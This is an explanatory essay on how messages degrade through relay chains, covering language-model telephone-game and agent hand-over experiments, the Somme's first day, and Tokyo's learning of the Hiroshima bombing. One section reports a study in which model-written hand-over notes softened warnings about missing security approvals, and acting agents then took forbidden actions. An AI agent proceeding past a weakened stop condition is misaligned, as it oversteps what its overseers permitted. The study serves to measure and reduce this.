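The most frequent error he found was a failure to "pass the word". A patrol leader might change the formation without everybody hearing of it, and the men at the rear would then shoot at movement ahead that turned out to be their own patrol. Sentries shot at returning patrols because nobody had told them when and where to expect them. Someone who doesn't get a message of this kind goes on acting on the old information.

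Born reports that subordinates sometimes told a superior they had reached a checkpoint when they were still short of it, which put them at risk from their own artillery. He explains this with earlier research that found people distort what they tell a superior to please him, and distort it more when he has more influence over them.

Born collected errors only from failed operations, so he can't show that successful operations had fewer. After-action reports are also summaries written for commanders. An officer who shades the truth about his position over the radio may do the same in the written report, so the archive probably understates this kind of error.

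### Language models as relays

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, increasingly pass work to one another in writing, and researchers can run thousands of these hand-overs cheaply. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps each, using six models and 20 starting texts. They told the models to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and tracked tone, difficulty and length, but not facts. Rude texts quickly lost their rudeness, and looser instructions shifted texts more strongly towards the style the model tended to produce. Results after one step did not reliably predict results after many. On one task, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic than Mistral-7B's.

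In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times, with at least two hand-overs in each round. A larger model then split each result into claims and checked how many of them the original supported. On news articles, accuracy fell roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. One text translated through Thai was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell on a bend and wrote off a passing car. By the hundredth round, it was about a small car that received compensation after a large rock hit it and caused an explosion. When each round went through several languages and a mixture of models, the original supported only 5% to 8% of the claims after ten rounds.

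Accuracy held up much better when Mohamed and colleagues removed nearly all the randomness from the model's word choice. In a French chain, it fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. The formula that multiplies the signal by 1 − 2e at every relay assumes that each relay makes new random errors. A relay without randomness presumably settles on a wording that it translates back into itself, so the message stops changing. Stricter instructions also helped. The models were small, and real hand-overs rarely involve a hundred translations, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

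Unlike a translator, who receives the whole text, a relay that has to summarise must also decide what matters, and it may not know yet. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. Each game's rules fit into 300 characters, and models given such a statement score close to full marks. In the main experiment, eight agents (copies of a language model that act on their own) each played one round and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. For comparison, a single agent played all eight rounds and remembered everything.

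All six models learned less in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience. For four models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent in its fourth round, and for the other two it did worse. Liu then changed one part of the hand-over at a time. The table gives average scores for gpt-6.1-sol over the last four rounds, on the ten games where its chain lost most.

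| Arrangement | What the next player receives | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | Note based on the last note and one round of play | 1.65 |
| Chain whose note-writers can read all earlier rounds | Note of the same length | 3.47 |
| Chain without notes | Full record of all earlier rounds | 4.29 |
| Single agent | Its own memory of all earlier rounds | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent caused no loss. Shortening the record to 300 characters lost 0.8 points, and writing each note from the previous note lost another 1.8. These losses are larger than is typical because Liu chose the ten games for their large losses, some of which were probably bad luck that a new run wouldn't repeat. Across all 56 games, letting the writers read the full record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost.

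A correct fact in one of this model's notes was still correct in the next 89% of the time, but writers supplied a missing fact only 14% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 16% of the time. Agents passed on conclusions well, but when a rule took several rounds to see, they had not yet concluded it, and the observations that would have revealed it were lost. Raising the length limit to 1,500 characters helped, probably because it left room for raw observations, while telling writers to keep a ledger of confirmed, excluded and open points did not.

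The equivalent at the dam would be to send the keeper's log up with each summary. A clerk who reads "slight seepage, clear" on Monday and again on Thursday may reasonably leave both entries out of the summary. Without the log, the county then has no earlier observations to compare with when muddy water appears on Sunday.

People may lose less information than language models do. Liu cites an experiment by Tessler and colleagues (2021) in which chains of eight people left each other messages about unfamiliar video games and learned about as fast as individuals who kept playing. Liu's agents had a harder task, because each faced a new layout and couldn't just follow its predecessor's route.

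### Warnings that turn into remarks

A warning can weaken as it is passed on, even when the message still mentions the problem. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,296 simulated office tasks in which one agent correctly identified a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval for sending out a document. A model then wrote a hand-over note, and another agent acted on it. When the note repeated the warning unchanged, the second agent never took the forbidden action. When the note left the approval to somebody downstream without naming them, the warning was weakened in 77% of notes and the agent took the forbidden action in 61% of cases. Notes condensed through several stages weakened the warning in 97% of cases but led to forbidden action in only 32%, so counting only forbidden actions would have missed most of the weakened warnings. However, the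 model produced those stages within a single response, so this wasn't a chain of separate relays.

Sun and colleagues next repaired 64 notes, most of them badly weakened. Before the repair, agents recognised the reason to stop 6% of the time and took the forbidden action 85% of the time. The repair added an instruction to stop and stated what was missing, who could supply it and what to do in the meantime. Recognition rose to 99% and forbidden actions fell to zero. Leaving out only the instruction to stop raised forbidden actions to 7%, while leaving out any one of the other three parts had no effect on them.

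The experiment's design produced part of this effect. The acting agents had instructions to obey an explicit stop but to proceed if a note contained only a caveat, and the notes came from conditions designed to weaken warnings, so the 85% doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. But an officer under a confirmation rule that forbids acting on unconfirmed reports has much the same instructions.

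Telling the acting agents to check for approval themselves cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, even though the notes did not change. The instruction protects only the agents who receive it, and anyone else who later picks up the same note may still read in it that the missing approval is a formality.

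## The Somme, 1 July 1916: cut telephone lines and false reports of success

At 7:30 in the morning on 1 July 1916, after a week of bombardment, British infantry attacked the German trenches near the River Somme in northern France. The army suffered 57,470 casualties that day, 19,240 of them fatal, according to Veterans Affairs Canada's *The Opening Day, Battle of the Somme, 1916*. The relays on the Somme, unlike those in most of the experiments, lost their links under fire, while commanders well behind the front were deciding whether to send more men.

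### Six links from a company to Haig

A company's report had to cross six links to reach Sir Douglas Haig, who commanded the British forces in France. Battalion, brigade, division, corps and army headquarters each had to relay it. A battalion had four companies and about 1,000 men, a brigade had four battalions, and a division had three brigades. Most of the attacking corps belonged to the Fourth Army, under Sir Henry Rawlinson.

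Telephones, telegraphs and despatch riders connected the levels of command behind the British front line, and the telephones were fast. Historian Brian Hall's *The British Army, Information Management and the First World War* gives the average delay on telephone lines from Haig's headquarters in 1916 as two minutes to the front line and 20 minutes to London.

Even where these links were intact, heavy traffic could delay reports. The signal office of XIII Corps, at the southern end of the British attack, handled 2,980 telegrams and 1,400 despatch-rider messages in the first 24 hours, or about three a minute. It also took 726 telephone calls in the first 12 hours, about one a minute. The corps complained in 1916 that telegrams were too long and many calls were unnecessary.

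British signalling was most weakly organised near the front, where shells were most likely to cut the telephone wire. In *Organisation*, the first chapter of his book on British communications, Hall explains that the army's Signal Service was responsible only as far forward as battalion headquarters. Beyond that, each battalion relied on its own signallers, who in 1914 were a sergeant and 16 men trained almost entirely in visual signalling. In most battalions they answered to the adjutant, an officer with many other duties who usually knew little about signalling. The army extended telephone cable to the front trenches in early 1915, which gave these men a job they hadn't trained for. The brigade's signalling officer was supposed to coordinate their work, but a battalion's signal officer could refuse his instructions.

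### Past the end of the cable

Troops who crossed no man's land left the buried telephone cable behind. They could unroll a temporary line as they went, but Scientific American's *The Telephone at War, 1916* notes that such a wire could break anywhere along its length. Runners had to cross the same ground under shellfire. *Co-ordination*, a short account of the army's tactics, says that even where attacks succeeded on 1 July, the news reached headquarters too late to be useful.

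In December 1916 the army told signallers to follow close behind an attack and bury cables in a "ladder", two lines with cross-connections, so that one break wouldn't disable the network. If, for example, a cable has ten stretches and shelling has a 20% chance of cutting each one, a single cable survives 11% of the time, and at least one of two separate cables survives 20% of the time. With a cross-connection at the end of every stretch, a message fails only if shells cut both cables in the same stretch, so it gets through 66% of the time. The real gain was probably smaller, because one shell can cut two cables that lie close together.

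On 1 July the attackers instead depended on runners, flares, pigeons and observers in aircraft. The observers in aircraft could report without the men on the ground having to send anything. Each Newfoundlander wore a shiny tin triangle on his back so that airmen and artillery observers could identify him. But German riflemen could also see the triangles on the wounded lying in the open whenever they moved. One soldier's diary describes the early morning as too hazy for aircraft.

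The commanders of X Corps and the 36th Division had observation posts built in treetops so that they could watch the German lines themselves instead of relying on relayed reports. This worked only for the ground they could see.

Mike Bullock and Laurence Lyons argue that battalions could have had portable radios on 1 July if the army had quickly developed the wireless telephone that engineers demonstrated in February 1916. Hall, in *Missed Signals*, replies that this would have left about four months, while the tank needed 15 months from its first demonstration to its first battle. Britain was also short of the skilled glass-blowers who made radio valves, and early sets suffered from interference, jamming, short range and poor power supplies. One of the engineers later recalled that it was unwise to show the device to senior commanders, because they expected it to solve everything. Hall's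 argument is stronger, because much work remained between a working demonstration and thousands of sets that could survive in a trench.

### Two battalions in Serre

VIII Corps attacked at the northern end of the Fourth Army's front with three divisions. The 31st faced the village of Serre, the 4th was in the middle, and the 29th faced Beaumont-Hamel. The attack failed along the whole corps front, but for part of the day people believed that British troops had taken Serre.

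The belief that Serre had been taken appears in Dorset Council's *1 Jul Assembly Trenches*, an entry from the diary of a sergeant-major whose unit was between the 29th Division and the division attacking Serre. He wrote that the division on his left had taken the village, but that everybody had to go back because the 29th was held up. He also called the attack "well carried out" and casualties "slight", though he may have meant only those of his own unit. He can't have been far from the fighting, yet his account of the neighbouring division's attack was wrong. The entry shows that the story was spreading between neighbouring units as well as up the chain of command, though it doesn't show how the story reached corps headquarters.

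Haig's diary for 1 July records what reached him as commander-in-chief. He noted that VIII Corps said it had begun well, and that two of its battalions had occupied Serre and were apparently cut off there. He added that further reports inclined him to believe that few of the corps's men had left their trenches.

These two statements are hard to reconcile, and both misled him. Later accounts credit small parties from the 31st Division with reaching the village, so the first report may have been true of a few dozen men for a short time. By the time it reached Haig, it still named the village but described two battalions, or about 2,000 men at full strength. Such an error also affects tactics, because gunners can't shell a village that may be full of their own infantry.

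Haig inferred the second statement from poor results and scarce news. A corps would gain no ground and send few reports from the German lines whether it never attacked or attacked and lost its leading battalions within minutes. As with the dead telephone line at the dam, no one could tell from the silence alone which had happened. Haig chose the explanation that reflected badly on the troops, but the fate of the 1st Newfoundland Regiment, which belonged to this corps, refutes it.

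### The flare at Beaumont-Hamel

The Newfoundlanders were a battalion of the 88th Brigade, which the 29th Division held in reserve. The division's other two brigades, the 86th and 87th, attacked first. The table shows the morning's sequence from Veterans Affairs Canada and adds what the Newfoundland officers could see at 7:30, from Legion Magazine's *Ill-fated trench raiders*.

| Time | On the ground | What people behind the attack knew |
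|---|---|---|
| 7:30 | The first battalions attack. Most stop at or short of the German wire | Newfoundland officers at 88th Brigade headquarters see men falling back into the British trench |
| 8:45 | The Newfoundland and Essex battalions get orders by telephone to advance | The brigade can't say whether the first German trench is in British hands |
| 9:15 | The Newfoundlanders advance alone | The Essex battalion is still struggling through blocked trenches |
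| 9:45 | Most of the Newfoundlanders are dead or wounded | Their commander reports to the brigade that the attack has failed |
| 10:50 | The Essex battalion is in position | The division has called off all attacks, but the battalion doesn't know |

The best-known explanation for the 8:45 order is that Major General Beauvoir de Lisle, the division's commander, misread a signal. According to Library and Archives Canada, he mistook German flares for a signal of success from the 87th Brigade. Veterans Affairs Canada doesn't mention a flare. In its account, de Lisle and his staff were trying to make sense of many confusing messages from observation posts, aircraft and the two leading brigades, which suggested that some troops had got beyond the first German line. Both accounts could be true if the flare was one message among several, but then it explains less of the decision than is usually claimed.

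A flare is a poor substitute for a telephone because it carries a single fact and headquarters can't ask questions through it. To take invented numbers, suppose that before the flare there was a 30% chance that the 87th Brigade had taken the trench. Suppose also that a successful unit manages to fire its flare half the time, and that the Germans fire similar-looking flares 40% of the time, whether or not the attack succeeds. The chance of seeing a flare is then 70% if the attack has succeeded and 40% if it has failed, so seeing one raises the probability of success only from 30% to 43%. If the Germans had never fired such flares, seeing one would have proved that the attack had succeeded. The value of such a signal depends on how often something else produces it, and de Lisle had no quick way to find that out during the battle.

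The hopeful messages were also partly true. On the right of the attack, some men of the 1st Inniskillings had broken through as far as the third German line, and de Lisle ordered support for the attack on the right. As at Serre, headquarters did not know how small the success was. A few men deep in the German position, with nobody behind them, did not make it safe for a fresh battalion to cross the open ground in front of it.

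The last link in the chain, the telephone line from the brigade to the Newfoundlanders, was working. When the order came, the Newfoundlanders asked whether the first German trench had been taken. According to their war diary, the brigade replied that the situation "was not cleared up". They then asked whether they should attack without waiting for the Essex battalion, and the brigade said yes. De Lisle had turned contradictory messages into a firm order, which is an example of uncertainty absorption. Unusually, the battalion discovered the uncertainty by asking one question. But the order stood, because neither the battalion nor, apparently, the brigade treated an unanswered question as a reason to stop. Better telephones wouldn't have changed that, though giving the officer on the spot more discretion might have.

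The advance began from a support trench 200 metres behind the British front line, because dead and wounded men had blocked the trenches leading forward. As the Newfoundlanders came over the skyline, they were almost the only troops moving on the battlefield. The battalion's fighting strength was about 929, of whom 22 officers and 758 other ranks took part in the advance. Within 15 to 20 minutes, about 85% of them were dead, dying or wounded. Lieutenant Colonel Hadow, the battalion's commander, watched this from a forward headquarters and reported it accurately to the brigade commander in a nearby dugout within half an hour of the start of the advance.

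De Lisle stopped all attacks at some point before 10:50, but the message didn't reach the Essex battalion. Its two leading companies went forward and lost about 250 men before their commanding officer stopped them. By then the order they were acting on was more than two hours old, and the reports it was based on were older still. A timeout could have helped, such as an instruction to ask again if the battalion wasn't in position by 9:30.

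### Counting the casualties

Casualty figures are a rough measure of how much information had reached the top a day later. In his diary for 2 July, which appears in the National Library of Scotland's *Haig continues attrition despite casualty rate*, Haig recorded an estimate of "over 40,000" total casualties. He thought this "cannot be considered severe in view of numbers engaged" and the length of the front.

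The total of 57,470 covers 1 July alone. The library's transcription of the entry gives no period for Haig's figure, but the library's caption to the facsimile, *Haig's diary entry*, says it covers the day before. If the caption is right, the estimate was up to 30% too low. If the estimate also included losses from the morning of 2 July, it left out even more of the first day's losses.

Some of this gap is delay rather than decay, because on 2 July there was not yet a correct total to distort. A missing man might be dead, in a hospital, with another unit or in a shell hole, and some of the Newfoundland wounded lay out for four nights. The Western Front Association's *The True Texture of the Somme* similarly says that nobody could assess the scale of the disaster on 2 July, although everybody near the front knew that something awful had happened.

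The Newfoundland figures suggest that the shortfall arose above battalion level. Only 68 of the men who had gone forward were available for roll call the next day, but about 110 had come through unhurt. Subtracting 68 from the 780 who attacked gives 712 casualties, which may be the source of the common figure of "more than 700", repeated in Veterans Affairs Canada's *Battle of Beaumont-Hamel*. A week later, the battalion's diary put the day's losses at 684. The battalion's first count was therefore slightly too high, even though the first total at the top of the reporting chain was much too low. One battalion is thin evidence, but missing returns from whole units would explain this pattern better than somebody softening the total.

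The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Battle of Beaumont-Hamel* reports that the first accounts to reach the public in Newfoundland also described a glorious victory, and that families learned the truth over the following weeks.

### Who was left to send a report

A unit that has lost its officers, signallers and runners can't report that it has failed. If successful units are better able to send messages, the reports that reach headquarters will overstate success even if every report is honest. This selection effect can be large. Suppose that three battalions out of ten get into the German trenches and the other seven break up in no man's land. Each successful battalion has a 40% chance of getting a message back, and each broken one has a 10% chance. On average, headquarters would receive 1.2 reports of success and 0.7 of failure, so about 63% of its reports would describe success when only 30% of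 the attacks had succeeded.

A staff officer who knew this could correct for it by counting the battalions that hadn't reported, since 78% of them have failed in this example. But the officer would need a list of which battalions should have reported and by when, and someone with time to check it while three messages a minute were coming in.

Haig's visit to the wounded had the same bias. On 2 July he went to two casualty clearing stations, the field hospitals behind the front, and found the men "in wonderful spirits". He saw only men who could walk or whom stretcher-bearers had reached, and most soldiers wouldn't complain to a visiting commander-in-chief.

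Broken links don't always bias reports towards good news, however. The Newfoundlanders were destroyed in full view of their commander, who was close to a brigade headquarters, so their failure was easy to report. The success of the Inniskillings who reached the third German line was very hard to report because they were on the far side of no man's land. Many attacks on 1 July failed near the British trenches, where there were plenty of witnesses and telephones, while the successes were beyond the end of the cable. The bias depended on whether anyone who saw the result could still reach a working link. A bias towards success is plausible where a battalion's headquarters went forward with the men and came under the same fire, but it may have run the other way where headquarters stayed behind.

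Bad news also got out by other routes. *1 July 1916; Saturday* (Linfoot, 2016) is the diary of a private soldier who spent the day behind the lines near the Bapaume road. He noted that the Lincolns had captured the first German line, adding "we heard", but also that the 8th Division had lost about half its strength. He saw horse ambulances galloping back full of wounded. He may have had a more accurate picture of one division's losses than some headquarters did, because the ambulances carried evidence of failure without anyone having to write a report.

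### Plans and hopes

Some historians put less weight on broken links. Martin van Creveld, in *Command in War* (1985), attributes the outcome at the Somme to a detailed timetable that left little room to respond to events. Tim Travers, in *The Killing Ground* (1987), describes senior officers who hesitated to bring Haig unwelcome views, which is closer to the self-interested filtering that Downs and Tullock described.

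The timetable explains most of the losses in the first attack at Beaumont-Hamel. At 7:20 the British exploded a mine under a German strongpoint, which warned the defenders ten minutes before the assault. At 7:30 the field guns moved their fire 100 yards beyond the German front trench, then another 100 yards every two minutes. By 7:40 the shells were falling about 500 yards further on, while the infantry were still in front of the wire. A message sent by runner would have arrived too late to bring the barrage back. A working telephone in no man's land might have helped, but only if the plan had allowed a battalion to stop the guns.

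The plan already had the Newfoundlanders advancing at about 10:00, so even without the flare they might have walked into the same fire 45 minutes later. But the first brigades were supposed to have taken the German trenches by then, and de Lisle did stop the attacks during the morning. It is impossible to know whether he would have stopped them before 10:00 without the Newfoundlanders' losses to convince him. If he would have, the battalion lost most of its men because of the mistaken reports.

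The plan and the poor communications weren't really independent causes. A commander who expects to lose touch with his troops has good reason to fix their movements in advance, which makes any report that does arrive less useful to him. Hall (2017) says that tenuous communications added to the difficulties of command, which is a weaker claim than that they caused the disaster. This weaker claim fits the evidence from the 29th Division, where better information could have done little for the first battalions to advance but might have kept two more out of the attack.

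Optimism mattered most where the evidence was mixed. De Lisle had contradictory messages and acted on the hopeful ones, after a bombardment that the British were confident would wreck the defences. Haig may have done the same. His casualty figure was too low, but even that figure, over 40,000, was an enormous loss for a day or two, and he judged it acceptable and pressed on. He might well have made the same decision had he known the correct figure of 57,470.

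## Hiroshima, August 1945: how Tokyo learned of a city that had stopped answering

At 8:15 a.m. on 6 August 1945, an American B-29 bomber dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, a city of about 255,000 people in western Japan. British headquarters on the Somme had known which battalions were attacking and should have sent news, but nobody in Tokyo was waiting for news from Hiroshima, so Tokyo's first sign of the attack was that the city had stopped answering. By evening the Emperor had heard that most of the city had been destroyed, but the Japanese military did not officially accept that the weapon was atomic until 10 August.

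### A station off the air

The best-known account is in *The Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946), a report by the Manhattan Engineer District, the US Army organisation that built the bomb. At 8:16 the control operator of the Japanese Broadcasting Corporation in Tokyo noticed that the Hiroshima station had gone off the air. He tried another telephone line, which was also dead. About twenty minutes later, the railway telegraph centre in Tokyo found that the main line had stopped working just north of Hiroshima. Small railway stops within ten miles of the city sent confused reports of a terrible explosion. All of this went to the headquarters of the General Staff.

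The staff kept calling the army's control station in Hiroshima and got no answer. They knew there had been no large air raid and the city held no large store of explosives. Most of them concluded that nothing serious had happened and that a few true facts had grown into a rumour. They still ordered a young officer to fly to Hiroshima, survey the damage and return with reliable information.

The staff in Tokyo went wrong when they ruled out every cause they knew of and took the result as good news. Two telephone lines, the railway telegraph and the army station had all failed. As with the dead lines at the dam, this pointed to disaster unless the failures shared a harmless cause. A fault at a telephone exchange might explain the loss of the two telephone lines, but not the explosion that railway workers had reported from miles away. The staff had no explanation that fitted everything because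 they weren't considering a single bomb that could destroy a city. They were right to send somebody to look, even though they expected him to find very little.

The army had also concentrated its communications in Hiroshima, where the Second General Army, responsible for defending western Japan, had its headquarters. According to JACAR, a digital archive of Japanese government records, the communications ministry opened a bureau there on 25 July, at the army's request, to oversee its regional offices from Osaka to Kyushu. Twelve days later, the bomb hit the witnesses, the headquarters that should have reported the attack, and the office that managed the communication links. It damaged about 80% of the telephone system, and no service returned until 15 August.

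The officer flew for about three hours and saw the smoke from nearly 100 miles away. He landed south of the city, reported to Tokyo and began to organise relief instead of flying back. The Manhattan Engineer District doesn't explain what link he used. The link matters for any verification mission because an officer who has to fly back to report takes twice as long to deliver his answer.

Japanese sources support the general picture better than the details. Hiroshima for Peace's *Coverage of the Atomic Bombing*, which draws on diaries, memoirs and company histories, confirms that the broadcasting station burned down, that telephone and telegraph services failed, and that people in Tokyo doubted the first reports. Its account of 6 August mentions neither the control operator nor the officer's flight, though a history of press coverage might well leave them out. The website Old Magazine Articles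 attributes the control-operator story to a young Japanese army major who spoke to American investigators. He was probably also the officer in the aircraft, in which case he witnessed the flight but not what happened in the control room. Later histories that repeat the 8:16 story would then not independently confirm it.

### Reports that got out

Some people did get messages out of Hiroshima that day. Satoshi Nakamura, an editor at the local branch of the Domei news agency, was in a suburb to the west when the bomb fell. He saw black smoke, set off by bicycle and reached Hara, a radio station north of the city that Domei had chosen as its refuge from air raids. Surviving staff from the city's broadcasting station had got there on foot and by boat. They called Osaka on a line stations used to plan programmes, and Okayama answered.

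Nakamura reported that fire had completely destroyed Hiroshima and that about 170,000 people were dead. He put the time of his message at about 11:20, while an employee at the Okayama station remembered it as about 14:00. An employee at Domei's Okayama branch wrote the message down, but Hiroshima for Peace reports that the agency's head office in Tokyo didn't immediately believe the damage was so great.

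The editors had some reason to doubt Nakamura's death toll, which was more than double the American estimates of 66,000 to 80,000 made soon after the war. But they could have rejected the number and still believed that the city had burned down. When a report combines what a witness saw with what he guessed, a reader who finds the guess incredible may reject both.

Other messages were lost or late. A reporter for the *Mainichi* newspaper persuaded a police chief north of the city to send a message reporting "countless dead" over the police telephone at around noon, but it did not reach the newspaper's head office in Osaka. Staff of the local *Chugoku Shimbun* walked to the army's shipping headquarters in the port to ask for a wireless message, which went out a little after 21:30.

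The port headquarters had survived. By 8:50 its boat crews were fighting fires and rescuing the injured along one of the city's rivers, according to the Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum's *Relief Activities by the Akatsuki Corps on August 6*. An army unit with a working radio was therefore close to the destruction for most of the day. The 21:30 message was the newspaper's, and the unit may have reported to its own superiors hours earlier. Either Tokyo went without word for less time than the American account suggests, or the army failed to use a working link.

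The navy had its own reporting chain. Atomic Archive's *What Happened* describes reports from nearby towns of a "sinister cloud" and a "heavy roar", which puzzled more than alarmed the staff at the navy's underground headquarters in Tokyo. Staff at the Kure naval base, down the coast from Hiroshima, were close enough to see the flash. *Striving to fill voids in Hiroshima, evidence of victims remains* (Mizukawa, 2022) draws on the notes of Yukinao Kozu, an explosives researcher at the base, who saw a bluish-white light fill his workplace. The size of the smoke cloud convinced many of his colleagues that the weapon was unusual, and the base sent men to Hiroshima to find out more.

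At 19:50 an aide told the Emperor, citing the Navy Ministry, that an American bomber had attacked Hiroshima with "a special bomb" and flattened most of the city. The Japan Times (2014) found this in the official record of his reign and reported that it came 11 hours and 35 minutes after the bombing. The navy's information most likely came from Kure, though the newspaper doesn't trace it that far. The Emperor therefore had an essentially correct report of the damage on the first evening, but the cause was still unknown.

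### Truman names the weapon

Tokyo learned the cause from President Truman's announcement, made 16 hours after the explosion, when it was just after midnight in Japan. The Cabinet Intelligence Bureau picked up the American broadcast in the early hours of 7 August. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American air history, says this gave the Japanese government its first real knowledge of the nature of the attack. That is a fair description of when the government learned the cause, but news of the destruction had reached the palace more than four hours earlier.

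The enemy's broadcast bypassed the Japanese reporting chain, so no relay could soften or delay it, and it named the weapon correctly. But it came with a demand for surrender, which gave the sender a reason to exaggerate, and there was no earlier atomic attack to compare it with. Under NATO's later grading system, it would have been rated 6, "truth cannot be judged".

The table compares what people heard privately with what Japanese authorities announced. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center (2009) is the source for the 18:00 broadcast, and UPI (1945) is the source for the English text of the last statement.

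| Time in Japan | Source and audience | Weapon | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August, 11:20 or later | Nakamura to Domei | Not named | Fire has destroyed the city; 170,000 dead |
| 6 August, 18:00 | Radio, to the public | Incendiary bombs | Under investigation |
| 6 August, 19:50 | Navy Ministry information, to the Emperor | "Special bomb" | Most of the city flattened |
| 7 August, just after midnight | Truman, to the world | Atomic bomb | City useless to the enemy |
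| 7 August, Osaka newspaper | Regional army command in Osaka, to the public | Not named | "Some damage" |
| 7 August, 12:00 | Regional army command in Hiroshima, to the public | "High-performance tracer bomb" | Considerable damage to houses; fires mostly out |
| 7 August, 15:30 | Imperial Headquarters, to the public | "New type" | "Considerable damage" |

The public statements described much less damage than the aide had reported to the Emperor on the first evening. Imperial Headquarters announced "considerable damage" almost 20 hours after the aide's report. Broken communication links can't explain the difference, because the better information was already in Tokyo.

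Translation into English distorted even the communiqué. The text UPI carried said that the enemy had used "new type bombs", while Hiroshima for Peace translates the same sentence as "a new type of bomb". The American air history takes the plural and a mention of parachutes as a sign that some Japanese officials had mistaken measuring instruments, which the Americans had dropped by parachute, for bombs. The mention of parachutes is reasonable evidence, because UPI (1945) also reported Tokyo's claim that the bomb had come down by parachute. But Japanese nouns usually have the same form in the singular and plural, so a translator has to choose, which makes the plural weak evidence.

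### Two teams of investigators

On 7 August Kure sent a full survey team under Matao Mitsui, an officer who had worked on the navy's own atomic bomb research. Mitsui thought the weapon was nuclear but told his team not to assume so. They divided the city into ten districts and used the directions in which buildings and trees had fallen to locate the point beneath the explosion very accurately. They found people burned only on the side that had faced that point, and broken glass seven kilometres away. At Hiroshima Station the heat had burned away only the black parts of a printed timetable. One soldier told Kozu that the Americans must have sprayed sulphuric acid across the sky, but this couldn't explain damage over so wide an area.

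In its report of 8 August, the team judged an atomic weapon highly likely. According to Mizukawa, the report also cited information about Truman's statement. This was sensible, but it meant that the report and the broadcast were not fully independent confirmations. The burns, the glass and the fallen trees were evidence independent of Truman's statement. They showed a single, enormous explosion with intense heat, but couldn't by themselves show that the energy was nuclear.

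The second team came from Tokyo and included Yoshio Nishina, an atomic physicist at the Institute of Physical and Chemical Research. It isn't clear when it left. Foreign Minister Togo recalled the army telling the cabinet on the afternoon of 7 August that it had already sent a delegation, while Hisatsune Sakomizu, the cabinet's chief secretary, wrote that the cabinet decided at that meeting to send one. Nishina reached Hiroshima on 8 August. *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (Hasegawa, 2007) cites Sakomizu's 1964 memoir as evidence that Nishina's report arrived that evening, about 60 hours after the explosion.

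Two days later, on 10 August, army and navy investigators met in Hiroshima and formally confirmed that the weapon had been an atomic bomb. They used the Kure report and new evidence that could distinguish a nuclear explosion from a very large ordinary one. *Documenting Hiroshima of 1945* (Mizukawa and Yamashita, 2024) reports that soil and sand near the city centre were giving off radiation and that some survivors had remarkably few white blood cells. But a second atomic bomb had destroyed much of Nagasaki on 9 August, and the Japanese government was asking to surrender on the day the investigators met.

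### Links, doubt and interest

Destroyed links caused most of the first half-day's delay. The General Staff couldn't call Hiroshima, and Nakamura had to find a radio station outside the city. But the destroyed links don't explain Domei's disbelief, and they mattered little after 19:50. They also don't explain why Koichi Kido, the Emperor's closest adviser, learned of the atomic bomb only at noon on 7 August, although, according to Hasegawa, the Emperor had heard of it early that morning.

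Officials could reasonably have been unsure of the cause for a little under two days, from Truman's announcement until Nishina reported. Most Japanese military officers thought American atomic research was still at an early stage. On 7 August a government committee on countermeasures against the atomic bomb met for the first time, and representatives of the Technical Board insisted that the weapon was something else. According to Atomic Archive, they argued that American technique wasn't that advanced and that nobody would carry such an unstable device across the Pacific. They were wrong, but evidence could settle these technical arguments. Other officials seem to have taken the possibility seriously, since the committee was named for the atomic bomb.

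According to the National WWII Museum's *To Bear the Unbearable*, top naval leaders allowed that the bomb might have been atomic, but argued that the Americans couldn't have more, or that any others would be less powerful. The first argument was a fair guess, since on 1 August the Americans had enough material for only two bombs, although production was rising quickly. Nishina could not resolve the navy's doubt with his soil samples, because they contained no evidence of the size of the American stockpile.

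The army's position is harder to judge, because its doubt was reasonable but also convenient. In cabinet on 7 August, Army Minister Anami dismissed the American announcement as propaganda and insisted on waiting for the investigators. An army that wanted to continue the war would have wanted this delay even if it believed the announcement. In its favour, the army proposed an investigation, sent people to carry it out and let them reach an unwelcome conclusion.

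The army had scientific grounds to doubt that the bomb was atomic, but none for playing down the damage, as Togo recalled it seemed to do in cabinet. Hiroshi Shimomura, who ran the government's Information Bureau, gave direct evidence of a motive. He wrote in 1948 that the military opposed the term "atomic bomb" because it would give the public a severe psychological shock. Officials had good reason to blame the military after the defeat, but what happened in Hiroshima supports his account. A police official there warned reporters that merely saying the words was punishable, so people called the bomb *pikadon*, after the flash and the bang.

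The restriction continued for a time after the official finding. On 11 August the *Asahi* newspaper's Tokyo edition used "atomic bomb" in the headline of a dispatch from Zurich but "new type of bomb" in the headline about the government's protest to the United States. The *Chugoku Shimbun* first printed "atomic bomb" on 16 August, the day after the Emperor announced the surrender. For people in Hiroshima who relied on that newspaper, the notification lag was six days from the investigators' decision, or nine from the interception of Truman's broadcast.

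Vague public statements may also have contributed to deaths in Nagasaki. The authorities advised people to shelter from even the smallest group of American aircraft, but the air history argues that this advice had little effect without an explanation. When two aircraft approached on 9 August, very few people went to the shelters. (The Manhattan Engineer District says that there was no second alarm.) Workers deep in the city's tunnel shelters were unhurt. The air history blames the Japanese army's "stupidity" for part of the death toll, a view that suited the air force that dropped the bomb. Still, officials didn't need to know how the bomb worked to warn that one aircraft could destroy a city, and the Emperor's aide had enough information for that warning on the first evening. Such a warning would have reduced working time in a city that had already lost many hours to false alarms, but that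 loss was small compared with the danger.

### Whether confirmation changed anything

Historians disagree about how much the wait for Nishina delayed a decision. Sadao Asada treats the cabinet meeting of 7 August as a turning point at which Foreign Minister Togo proposed considering surrender at once, on the terms the Allies set at Potsdam in July. Richard Frank likewise thinks the American statements about the bomb gave Togo a reason to accept those terms. If they are right, Togo was ready to act on an unconfirmed report within a day, and the army's insistence on an investigation held him back.

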